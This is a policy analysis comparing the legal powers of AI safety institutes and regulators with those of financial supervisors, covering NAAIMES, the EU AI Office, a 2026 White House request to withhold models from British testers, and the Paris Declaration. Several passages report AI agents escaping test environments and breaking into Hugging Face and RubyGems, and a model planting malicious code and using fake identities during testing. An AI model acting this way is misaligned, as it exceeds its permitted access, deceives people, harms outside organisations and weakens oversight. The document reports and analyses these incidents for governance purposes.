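In 2013 the Basel Committee gave banks identical portfolios and compared the capital each would hold. The joint AI tests likewise hold the task constant to find out how much the result depends on the method. Both exercises showed that technical choices can affect results greatly, such as how many years of past prices a bank uses, who grades an AI model's answers and how many attempts the model gets.

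But each bank's model also determined how much capital the bank had to hold, so a lenient model saved the bank money. In the AI exercises, government institutes compared their own testing methods. To copy the bank exercise more closely, the network could ask several developers to test the same public AI model with their in-house methods, which would show whether any developer tends to report lower risks than the others.

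The Basel Committee could also judge the differences against a minimum capital ratio. The AI exercises have no equivalent. Suppose governments agreed that no more than 15% of a model's answers to a set of prompts could be unacceptable. In the Japanese sample of 400 answers, the human graders found 20% unacceptable and the AI grader found 10%, so the model would have failed according to the humans and passed according to the AI. Without such a limit, the disagreement has no legal consequence, and the institutes can treat it as a research finding.

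The exercises therefore have a different purpose from most of the financial reviews. Nobody compares a country's AI laws with an agreed text, as RCAP reviewers do with bank rules, or examines whether its authorities enforce them, as FATF evaluators do. The institutes also do not use the exercises to look for companies in breach. The institutes have made progress on a problem that any test-based limit would face, but their tests do not produce the evidence about chips and data centres that a cap on training compute would require.

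### Proposals to deepen the network

One of several proposals to make NAAIMES more like the financial networks is mutual recognition, under which members would accept each other's tests. According to *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI website about a report by The Future Society, this would spare developers repeated tests and save the institutes money. The article also warns that institutes could depend too heavily on each other, and a diplomatic dispute could then end the cooperation. The joint exercises suggest a further objection. If members grade the same answers differently, a developer could take its model to the most lenient institute and use the result everywhere. Members would probably need common grading rules and regular cross-checks before they could safely rely on each other's results.

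Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, countries with newer programmes would be associates, and companies, universities and others could be observers. China could join as an associate, or individual Chinese institutions could join as observers. This would let members work with China on shared risks without giving it access to everything. But existing members might still refuse, new ones might have weaker cybersecurity, and companies might gain too much influence. Adan, Guest and Araujo also recognised that a formal rank could disappoint those who expected a higher one. That seems a serious problem for China, since a government is unlikely to accept limits on its leading companies from a body in which it has no vote.

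Both publications also favour a secretariat. *Safer together* compares three ways of setting one up.

| Where the secretariat would be | Advantage | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| With a different member in turn, as in the G7 | Members share the work and the influence | Priorities change and experience disappears at each handover |
| Permanently in one country | Continuity and long-term planning | Other members may suspect the host of favouring its own priorities |
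| In an organisation such as the UN or the OECD | Wider legitimacy and more stable funding | Slow procedures, less attention to frontier AI, and more difficulty working with companies |

Adan, Guest and Araujo preferred a small secretariat with permanent British and American representatives and one to three rotating places. They did not want it to become a separate centre of power. Britain already provides some continuity as coordinator, but a secretariat would not in itself make members comply. The Financial Stability Board, for example, has a secretariat but cannot make its members keep to a timetable.

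Wider information sharing would do more to help members check each other's work. Institutes can share testing software and definitions of AI incidents at little risk. Test results are harder to share, because they may reveal how to use a model for a cyberattack, and a company may be less willing to cooperate if it knows that ten governments will see them. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues that testers should be open about a test's purpose and methods but able to withhold dangerous details, such as questions about chemical weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards.

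The most ambitious version would give all members access to models before release. Adan, Guest and Araujo advised against it in 2024 because more copies and more technical details would increase the risk of a leak, and because companies preferred to deal with individual governments. They also doubted that the network could persuade companies to take part. They thought developers had given the American and British institutes early access largely because the companies operated in those countries and had to take those governments seriously, whereas the network could not put comparable pressure on them.

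## What AI safety institutes may legally do, compared with financial supervisors

The American and British institutes see new models before release because developers agree to show them. If a developer refused, neither institute could compel access, because neither has statutory powers like a bank supervisor's. Among the bodies that do most of the network's testing, only the EU AI Office has such powers, and it could not use them until August 2026.

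### What a bank supervisor can do

The Basel Committee's Core Principles, last revised in 2024, set out the powers that national law should give a bank supervisor:

- grant licences, and reject applicants that do not meet the conditions
- demand information, through regular reports and full access to a bank's directors, staff and records
- inspect a bank on site
- order remedies, such as more capital, lower dividends or the removal of a manager
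- fine the bank or its managers
- withdraw the licence, or recommend that another authority withdraw it

These powers reinforce one another. A bank that hides its loan files risks a fine, and one that ignores the fine can lose the right to operate. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who must show, before the bank takes any deposits, that it will be sound. None of the governments compared below requires a developer to get a licence before training a model, so a government that wants to intervene must find out about the training and then identify a law that covers it.

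### Bodies that test by consent

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it the power to demand a model, read a developer's training records or delay a release. It works under agreements with developers, who can refuse a test or limit what the testers see.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's agreements with major developers as voluntary. Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before release for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the programme, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off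 Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second voluntary route. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, and the NSA runs classified tests of their hacking ability. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers this the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

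The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, argues that companies may feel obliged to take part anyway, because staying out could harm their reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

Other parts of the American government can compel AI companies. In June 2026 the administration used an export order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. OpenAI feared the same treatment and held back GPT-5.6 until the government approved it. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to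 an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But the government can use export controls and consumer law only for the purposes Congress set, and neither gives CAISI the right to test a model or pass a developer's records to a foreign institute.

Japan's institute belongs to a public agency that promotes information technology. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no fines. Singapore's institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Singapore has no general AI statute and relies mainly on voluntary testing schemes.

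South Korea's institute also belongs to a research organisation, but the science ministry has its own powers under the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send officials to a company's offices and order the company to correct the problem. The Act's safety duties cover systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, so they would apply to any developer approaching a cap of 10^27. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, even for a company that defies an order. The ministry also said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

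### An entry test like IOSCO's

Under an entry test like the one IOSCO sets for securities regulators, each government would have to state which statute lets its institute, or another public body, obtain a developer's records and send them abroad. It would also have to state what happens to a developer that refuses.

| Body | Demand records | Inspect or test without consent | Order remedies | Fine | Stop the activity | Would pass the entry test |
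|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bank supervisor | Yes | Yes, on site | Yes | Yes | Yes, by withdrawing the licence | Not applicable |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| US CAISI | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, through access to the model | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, on the EU market | In part |
| Japan's institute | No | No | No | No | No | No |
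| South Korea's institute | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| South Korea's science ministry | Yes, if it suspects a breach | Yes, on site | Yes | Up to 30 million won | Can order a breach to stop | In part |
| Singapore's institute | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Even the EU would not fully meet the terms of IOSCO's agreement. The AI Office can require documents that a developer must keep under the AI Act, and any further information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. If Japan adopted a compute cap and suspected a developer in Paris of exceeding it, the AI Office could demand the training records only if it needed them to enforce EU law. IOSCO's agreement does not allow that restriction. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign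 regulators that have agreed to protect it, so the EU would mainly need a new power to collect evidence on their behalf.

South Korea has a similar gap, because its ministry can act only on suspected breaches of Korean law. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore would fail the first question. Securities regulators were in much the same position in 2002. Most later obtained the powers they lacked, but it took IOSCO more than a decade of deadlines and penalties.

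### How the EU AI Office can force disclosure

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider must tell the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. The AI Office should therefore hear about a training run long before it reaches 10^27 operations, but only if the developer reports it.

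These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the enforcement powers followed a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year the AI Office relied on informal talks with providers, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission still says it will try these talks first and use its formal powers if they fail.

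Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers. Under Article 91 of the Act, the AI Office can demand technical documents, safety reports and other evidence of compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access through a software interface or other technical means, and may have to hand over source code. The AI Office can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before any evaluation.

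Under Article 93, the AI Office can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In a serious case, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. If the developer offers to fix the problem instead, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of less than €500 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover, for companies that withhold information or access. However, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) puts both offences under the same 3% ceiling. The difference matters because a developer with a breach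 to hide would often be better off withholding information if the penalty for doing so were a third of the penalty for the breach.

Articles 91 to 93 do not let the AI Office enter a data centre. Its evaluators could measure what a finished model can do, but they could not count the chips used to train it or look for a second model the developer never mentioned. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories asked the EU to build up the capacity to verify those declarations, including any about compute.

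The AI Office is also short of staff. According to Christoph, the unit responsible for the most advanced models is small, and few outside experts are qualified to test them. The think tank Pour Demain recommended in a report that at least 160 staff be in place by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### The first requests and the escaped agents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside testers and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions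 about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Two incidents in the summer then gave the AI Office a harder case. AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

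The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. In September, a spokesman had warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but by early December it had not announced any of these measures or a fine.

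Four months is too short to judge an enforcer. The Federal Reserve's examiners took much longer than that to issue a formal finding on how Silicon Valley Bank managed its interest rate risk. But the requests have already shown one advantage of statutory power. The AI Office could demand better documents when it found the companies' voluntary ones inadequate, whereas the British institute could only have asked again.

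### Models trained abroad or never released

The AI Act covers a model trained in Texas if the developer offers it in the EU. The enforcement powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative in the EU. This resembles the 1991 American law on foreign banks. The AI Office cannot send officials to Texas, but it can make a developer's access to European customers depend on answering questions about what happened there.

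That pressure depends on what the developer would lose by leaving. Suppose a company earns €4 billion a year in the EU and expects to earn an extra €10 billion elsewhere if it releases its next model before a rival does. It might give up a year of European sales rather than accept a delay. The AI Office could keep the model off the EU market, but the developer could still train it and sell it elsewhere.

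Models that a developer uses only internally are a harder problem, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, and that it was a stretch to treat an escaped test agent as a product in use. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

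The Commission has also made the broader claim that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. It said this to Tech Policy Press, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on this. The Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation.

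The preamble to the Act partly supports the Commission. It excludes models that companies use only internally, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble guides judges but doesn't create duties, so the courts may have to decide. The Commission's case seems strongest for a model that the developer later releases in the EU, because the AI Office could then ask how the developer handled risks during training. It is weakest for a model that stays inside a foreign company and never affects Europe.

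A developer could breach a waiting period by training a model it never releases. Under the narrow reading of the Act, even the network's most powerful member could not ask about that training, so a waiting period would depend heavily on which reading is correct.

### Proposals for new powers in the United States and Britain

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to a comparison by the news publication Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

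| Proposal | Main provisions | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Regulator with power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Covers release, so internal use could continue before approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

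Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That version required large developers to undergo independent audits, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and would have overridden some new state laws. Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, because its evaluators would work inside developers, much as American regulators station examiners full-time at the largest banks. The evaluators could notice a training run that the company had not reported, which no outside test of a finished model would reveal. An approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's would need fewer people but would still require a capable tester. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that an earlier plan for compulsory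 tests would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It added that, with only about five frontier developers, a government tester might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Another Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, a year-long violation would cost about $91 million, far less than the largest EU fines.

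In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms with their funding and under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI developers would pay most of the new body's costs, and independent experts would dominate its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Later, the most capable models would have to pass before they could enter the American market, wherever they were built. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

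The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The article supports the general idea but warns that companies would pay their own evaluators. Before 2008, credit rating agencies took fees from the firms whose securities they rated, and their ratings proved far too generous. The article also argues that the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan would probably not accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

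FINRA's authority depends on a law that requires nearly every brokerage firm dealing with the public to join it. It can demand members' records, fine members or expel them from the business. Hassabis's body would have no comparable authority in its voluntary stage. Even in the later stage, testing models before release would do little to enforce a cap on training compute unless the body could also see developers' training records.

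Britain has moved more slowly. The government promised in 2024 to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could delay both international agreement and domestic legislation, because a regulator without statutory powers has little to offer foreign colleagues who need evidence, and a government waiting for an international agreement has less reason to create those powers.

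### The case for testers without powers

Voluntary access let governments start testing long before they could have passed a law. The American and British institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, when the EU's enforcement powers were still well over a year away. Voluntary agreements can also change as quickly as the technology, because a tester who wants to try a new kind of hacking exercise can ask the developer without waiting for a parliament to amend a legal definition.

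Companies may also tell a researcher things they would keep from an enforcer. If a test result could lead to a fine of 3% of turnover, lawyers are likely to review every answer, and engineers may hesitate to mention a worrying result that nobody has asked about. This matters for frontier AI because developers often know more about a model's weaknesses than any outside tester. Because methods are still unsettled, informal conversations can be as useful as documents.

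The European experience gives this argument only limited support. Before August 2026, the AI Office held cooperative talks with developers, and most of the relevant ones signed its code of practice. Yet Soares recounts that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required. The AI Office could not yet impose a fine. A fine might not have produced the report, but the absence of an enforcer did not guarantee openness.

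Voluntary access is also easy to withdraw. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies grant it at their discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Other governments can interfere with it too, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked for models to be withheld from British testers.

A government could instead keep its institute as a voluntary tester and give the powers to another agency. American aviation has long worked similarly. Pilots report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which passes on the lessons without names, while the Federal Aviation Administration can still punish violations it discovers by other means. South Korea already separates its institute from the ministry that can order inspections. An entry test like IOSCO's would also allow this separation.

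The separation would suit capability tests, where the developer and the tester often both want to find a dangerous flaw before the public does. But a developer that has exceeded a compute cap has no reason to volunteer the records that would prove it, so the enforcing agency would need its own right to demand them and a way to detect unrecorded training runs.

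## The 2026 White House request to withhold models from British testers

The UK AI Security Institute cannot compel developers to hand over models, so it needs their consent. In September 2026 it became clear that the institute might also need the US government's consent. According to press reports, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before the institute received them. The White House reportedly dropped the request less than three weeks after it became public.

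### From the June export order to the October reversal

The institute had long had early access to Anthropic's models. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that by September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The testers looked for ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to improve its defences.

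In the summer of 2026 the US government began to intervene in who could use the strongest models, starting with the June export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When OpenAI limited the release of its next model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now choosing which organisations could use the companies' restricted models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

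On 1 September Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as the version for general use. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for work in biology and cybersecurity, and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before releasing it. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. That same week the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model.

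Politico reported the White House request on 24 September, citing a senior administration official and another person, both unnamed. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official also said the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this was the administration's policy for every new frontier model. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

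On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). A day later Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute would keep its early access, which Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as "very confident" about testing the latest models. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

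| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute | The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked both companies to wait for US tests | Two unnamed people, one of them a US official, told Politico; an unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed; Anthropic declined to comment |
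| OpenAI withheld a model because of the request | No confirmation; OpenAI declined to comment |
| The administration dropped the request | The Telegraph reported it; Narayan confirmed only that British access would continue |
| Narayan's lobbying brought this about | The Telegraph reported it; Narayan credited a recent AI summit with King Charles |

The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) records that neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters about the request. They also did not immediately respond to Reuters about the reversal.

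### Whether the request explains Anthropic's decision

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, so the request may not be the whole explanation. Ticong notes that Anthropic had also restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected US organisations, yet the British institute still tested it. If the policy covered every new frontier model, US agencies must have finished with Mythos 5 and Astra before the British tests began. That is possible, but none of the reports establishes it.

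Anthropic also had its own reason to withhold access. In July, during the institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake identities to get it approved. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The testers had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its monitoring. It might have kept a stronger hacking model from outside testers even if the White House had never asked. But its statement about widening access together with the US government suggests that Washington had some influence on the decision.

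What OpenAI did is even less clear. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to the models both companies released on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5, and counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Stan names only Mythos 5.1, which remains the only model the institute has acknowledged missing.

### How the White House could do this without breaking an agreement

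The institute's access came from voluntary arrangements with the companies. Britain and the United States both belong to NAAIMES, but its members have never promised each other access to models, so the White House broke no agreement. American testing is voluntary too, and the government updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in the spring, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump's June executive order had already provided for the US government to get models first, with 30 days of early access.

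A foreign tester can lose all its time with an unreleased model even if no one refuses it access outright. Suppose a developer gives US agencies a model 30 days before the public release, and they use all 30. If British testers must wait for the Americans to finish instead of starting alongside them, they have no time before the release unless the developer postpones it. They can still test the model afterwards, but too late to change the safeguards it launches with.

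The White House had only made a request, so the companies could in theory have refused. But three months earlier the government had used export controls to cut off Anthropic's foreign users, so both companies knew what it could do if they refused.

Under IOSCO's agreement, a securities regulator can cite national interest to refuse another regulator's request, but it must explain the refusal to that regulator. The White House had no such duty to Britain, and the public learned its reasons from an anonymous official.

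The security argument has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them, and every extra tester increases the risk of a leak. But British systems run much of the same software. When Narayan announced a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks, he said that two pilot projects had already used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. If British access is delayed to give American defenders a head start, an attacker who gets hold of the model in the meantime could use it against British systems before their defenders can.

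### What a host authority can do about a foreign bank

A foreign bank usually enters a country through a branch, which is legally part of the parent bank, or a subsidiary, which is a separate local company with its own capital. Both need a licence from the host authority, which can then supervise the local office under its ordinary powers and, in serious cases, close it.

The host still relies on the home authority for a view of the bank as a whole. For the largest banks, the home authority convenes a supervisory college, where regulators from the countries in which the bank operates share information. The host can also make entry depend on good information from the home country, as the United States did in its 1991 law on foreign banks. If a government forbade its banks to answer American questions, the banks could lose their American branches, so they would have a strong reason to lobby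 that government to lift the ban.

A host can also give up much of this control. European rules allowed Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, to collect deposits in Britain through a branch that Iceland mainly supervised, so Britain had little control over the bank. When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, about 300,000 British savers had money in its Icesave accounts, and the British government stepped in to repay them.

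### What hold Britain has over a model served from abroad

An AI developer can serve British customers from a data centre in Texas without an office in Britain. The table compares such a developer's position with that of a foreign bank that has a London branch.

| Host authority's power | Foreign bank with a London branch | AI model that Britons use over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| License it | The bank needs permission before it takes deposits | The developer needs no licence |
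| Demand records | The regulator can require the branch's records | The institute can only ask, and most of the records are abroad |
| Examine it | Examiners can visit the branch | The institute can use the public version, like any customer |
| Refuse entry | The regulator can reject or close the branch | Parliament would have to create the power |

The institute could test Fable 5.1 in place of Mythos 5.1 once Fable was on sale. But that version is a poor substitute because it blocks some of the hacking and biology tasks testers would most want to examine.

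On the day he confirmed that access would continue, the minister recalled in a speech that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. They had a legal right to enter a working mill without the owner's consent. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no comparable right over developers.

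Parliament could require developers to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain. That would give the institute some of the leverage that the EU AI Office has, although developers would lose less by leaving Britain, which is a smaller market. The law would also do little if the US government forbade a developer to comply. The developer would probably withdraw from Britain and obey the US government, which has authority over its headquarters, most of its staff and its data centres.

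Keeping a product out also protects a country less in AI than in banking. A bank that never opens in Britain cannot take British savers' deposits, but a criminal in a third country can use an AI model to attack a British hospital even if the model's developer has no customers in Britain. A country that barred the model would lose its benefits and still face much of the danger.

Britain has more power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its parent company is American. A British regulator with statutory powers could question its staff and demand records there. The White House request, as reported, concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies have a reason to keep working with the institute, because its experts find weaknesses that the companies want to fix, but this is unlikely to outweigh pressure from their own government.

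### The case that cooperation held

Supporters of networks can point out that British testers regained access within weeks, without a treaty, a tribunal or a new law. An inspectorate might not have done better, since North Korea refused the IAEA's inspectors despite their legal right of access. The reversal also suggests that the administration saw some value in British testing, or at least in good relations with Britain.

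Other members of the network could not count on the same result, especially those with small institutes and less influence in Washington. According to Bloomberg, Britain has the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and Narayan has a seat in the cabinet. The dispute was also fairly easy to settle because nobody had accused the companies of breaking a rule. A government hiding a developer's breach of a frontier AI limit would have a much stronger reason to keep foreign testers out and might not change its mind after a few weeks.

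Technical cooperation also continued despite the serious incident and the dispute over access. The institute and Anthropic both investigated why Mythos 5 had misbehaved in the July tests, and the institute published its findings on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI safety institutes that dates from May 2024. Under the terms in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also share more information, passing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. Canada had convened like-minded ministers on AI safety in September,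 so the renewal was part of a wider effort as well as a response to the White House.

The partnership is good evidence that institutes can keep exchanging methods and warnings during a dispute over access. It helps them less in examining models, because Britain and Canada agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and neither can give the other an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

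## Proposals for a network, a certifier or an inspectorate

British testers regained early access to American models because the White House changed its mind. Several proposals would make checks on AI developers depend less on the goodwill of one government. Some would build up the existing network of regulators and institutes. Another would create a certifier, an international body that checks how well each country supervises its developers but leaves that supervision to national regulators. The most demanding would send international inspectors into data centres.

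### A stability board modelled on the FSB

*The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who advises companies on political risk, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The board would monitor AI risks that could spread between countries and would help governments respond, with support from national regulators and standard-setting bodies. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compare to banks whose failure could endanger the financial system.

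Governments could set up such a board quickly by building on NAAIMES, much as the FSB took over the work of an older forum. The United States might accept it because it already belongs to the FSB, whose members can withdraw from any decision that does not fit their own law.

That freedom is also why the FSB could report delayed reforms to the G20 for years without speeding them up. Bremmer and Suleyman, who supported an FSB for AI, did not expect it to manage alone. They also wanted a scientific panel to assess the risks. To verify limits between the United States and China, they looked beyond the board to the monitoring and verification methods of arms control, which they wanted to apply to chips and data centres.

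### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The result was a declaration on AI safety and security, which the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents under that shorter name. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies. By the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), there were nine of each:

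- **States:** Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

The declaration remains open to others. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions.

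The signatories promise a common framework for testing models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the test results that are harmless to release, in a standard format, and to create a public repository for them. If they do, outsiders could see when two institutes get different results on the same model. Governments and companies promise to share warnings of serious incidents, though they have agreed only to explore whether they need a new mechanism to do so.

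NAAIMES has a small part in the plan. The signatories recognise that it can help make test methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They give it no new money, staff or powers, and do not ask it to check whether anyone keeps the promises. Only four of the nine states (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are members of NAAIMES in their own right.

Developers promise to have ways of shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than existing law, as lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies at that stage. But developers promise to support independent testing only where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". For the British institute, this means the voluntary access that the White House was able to interrupt in September.

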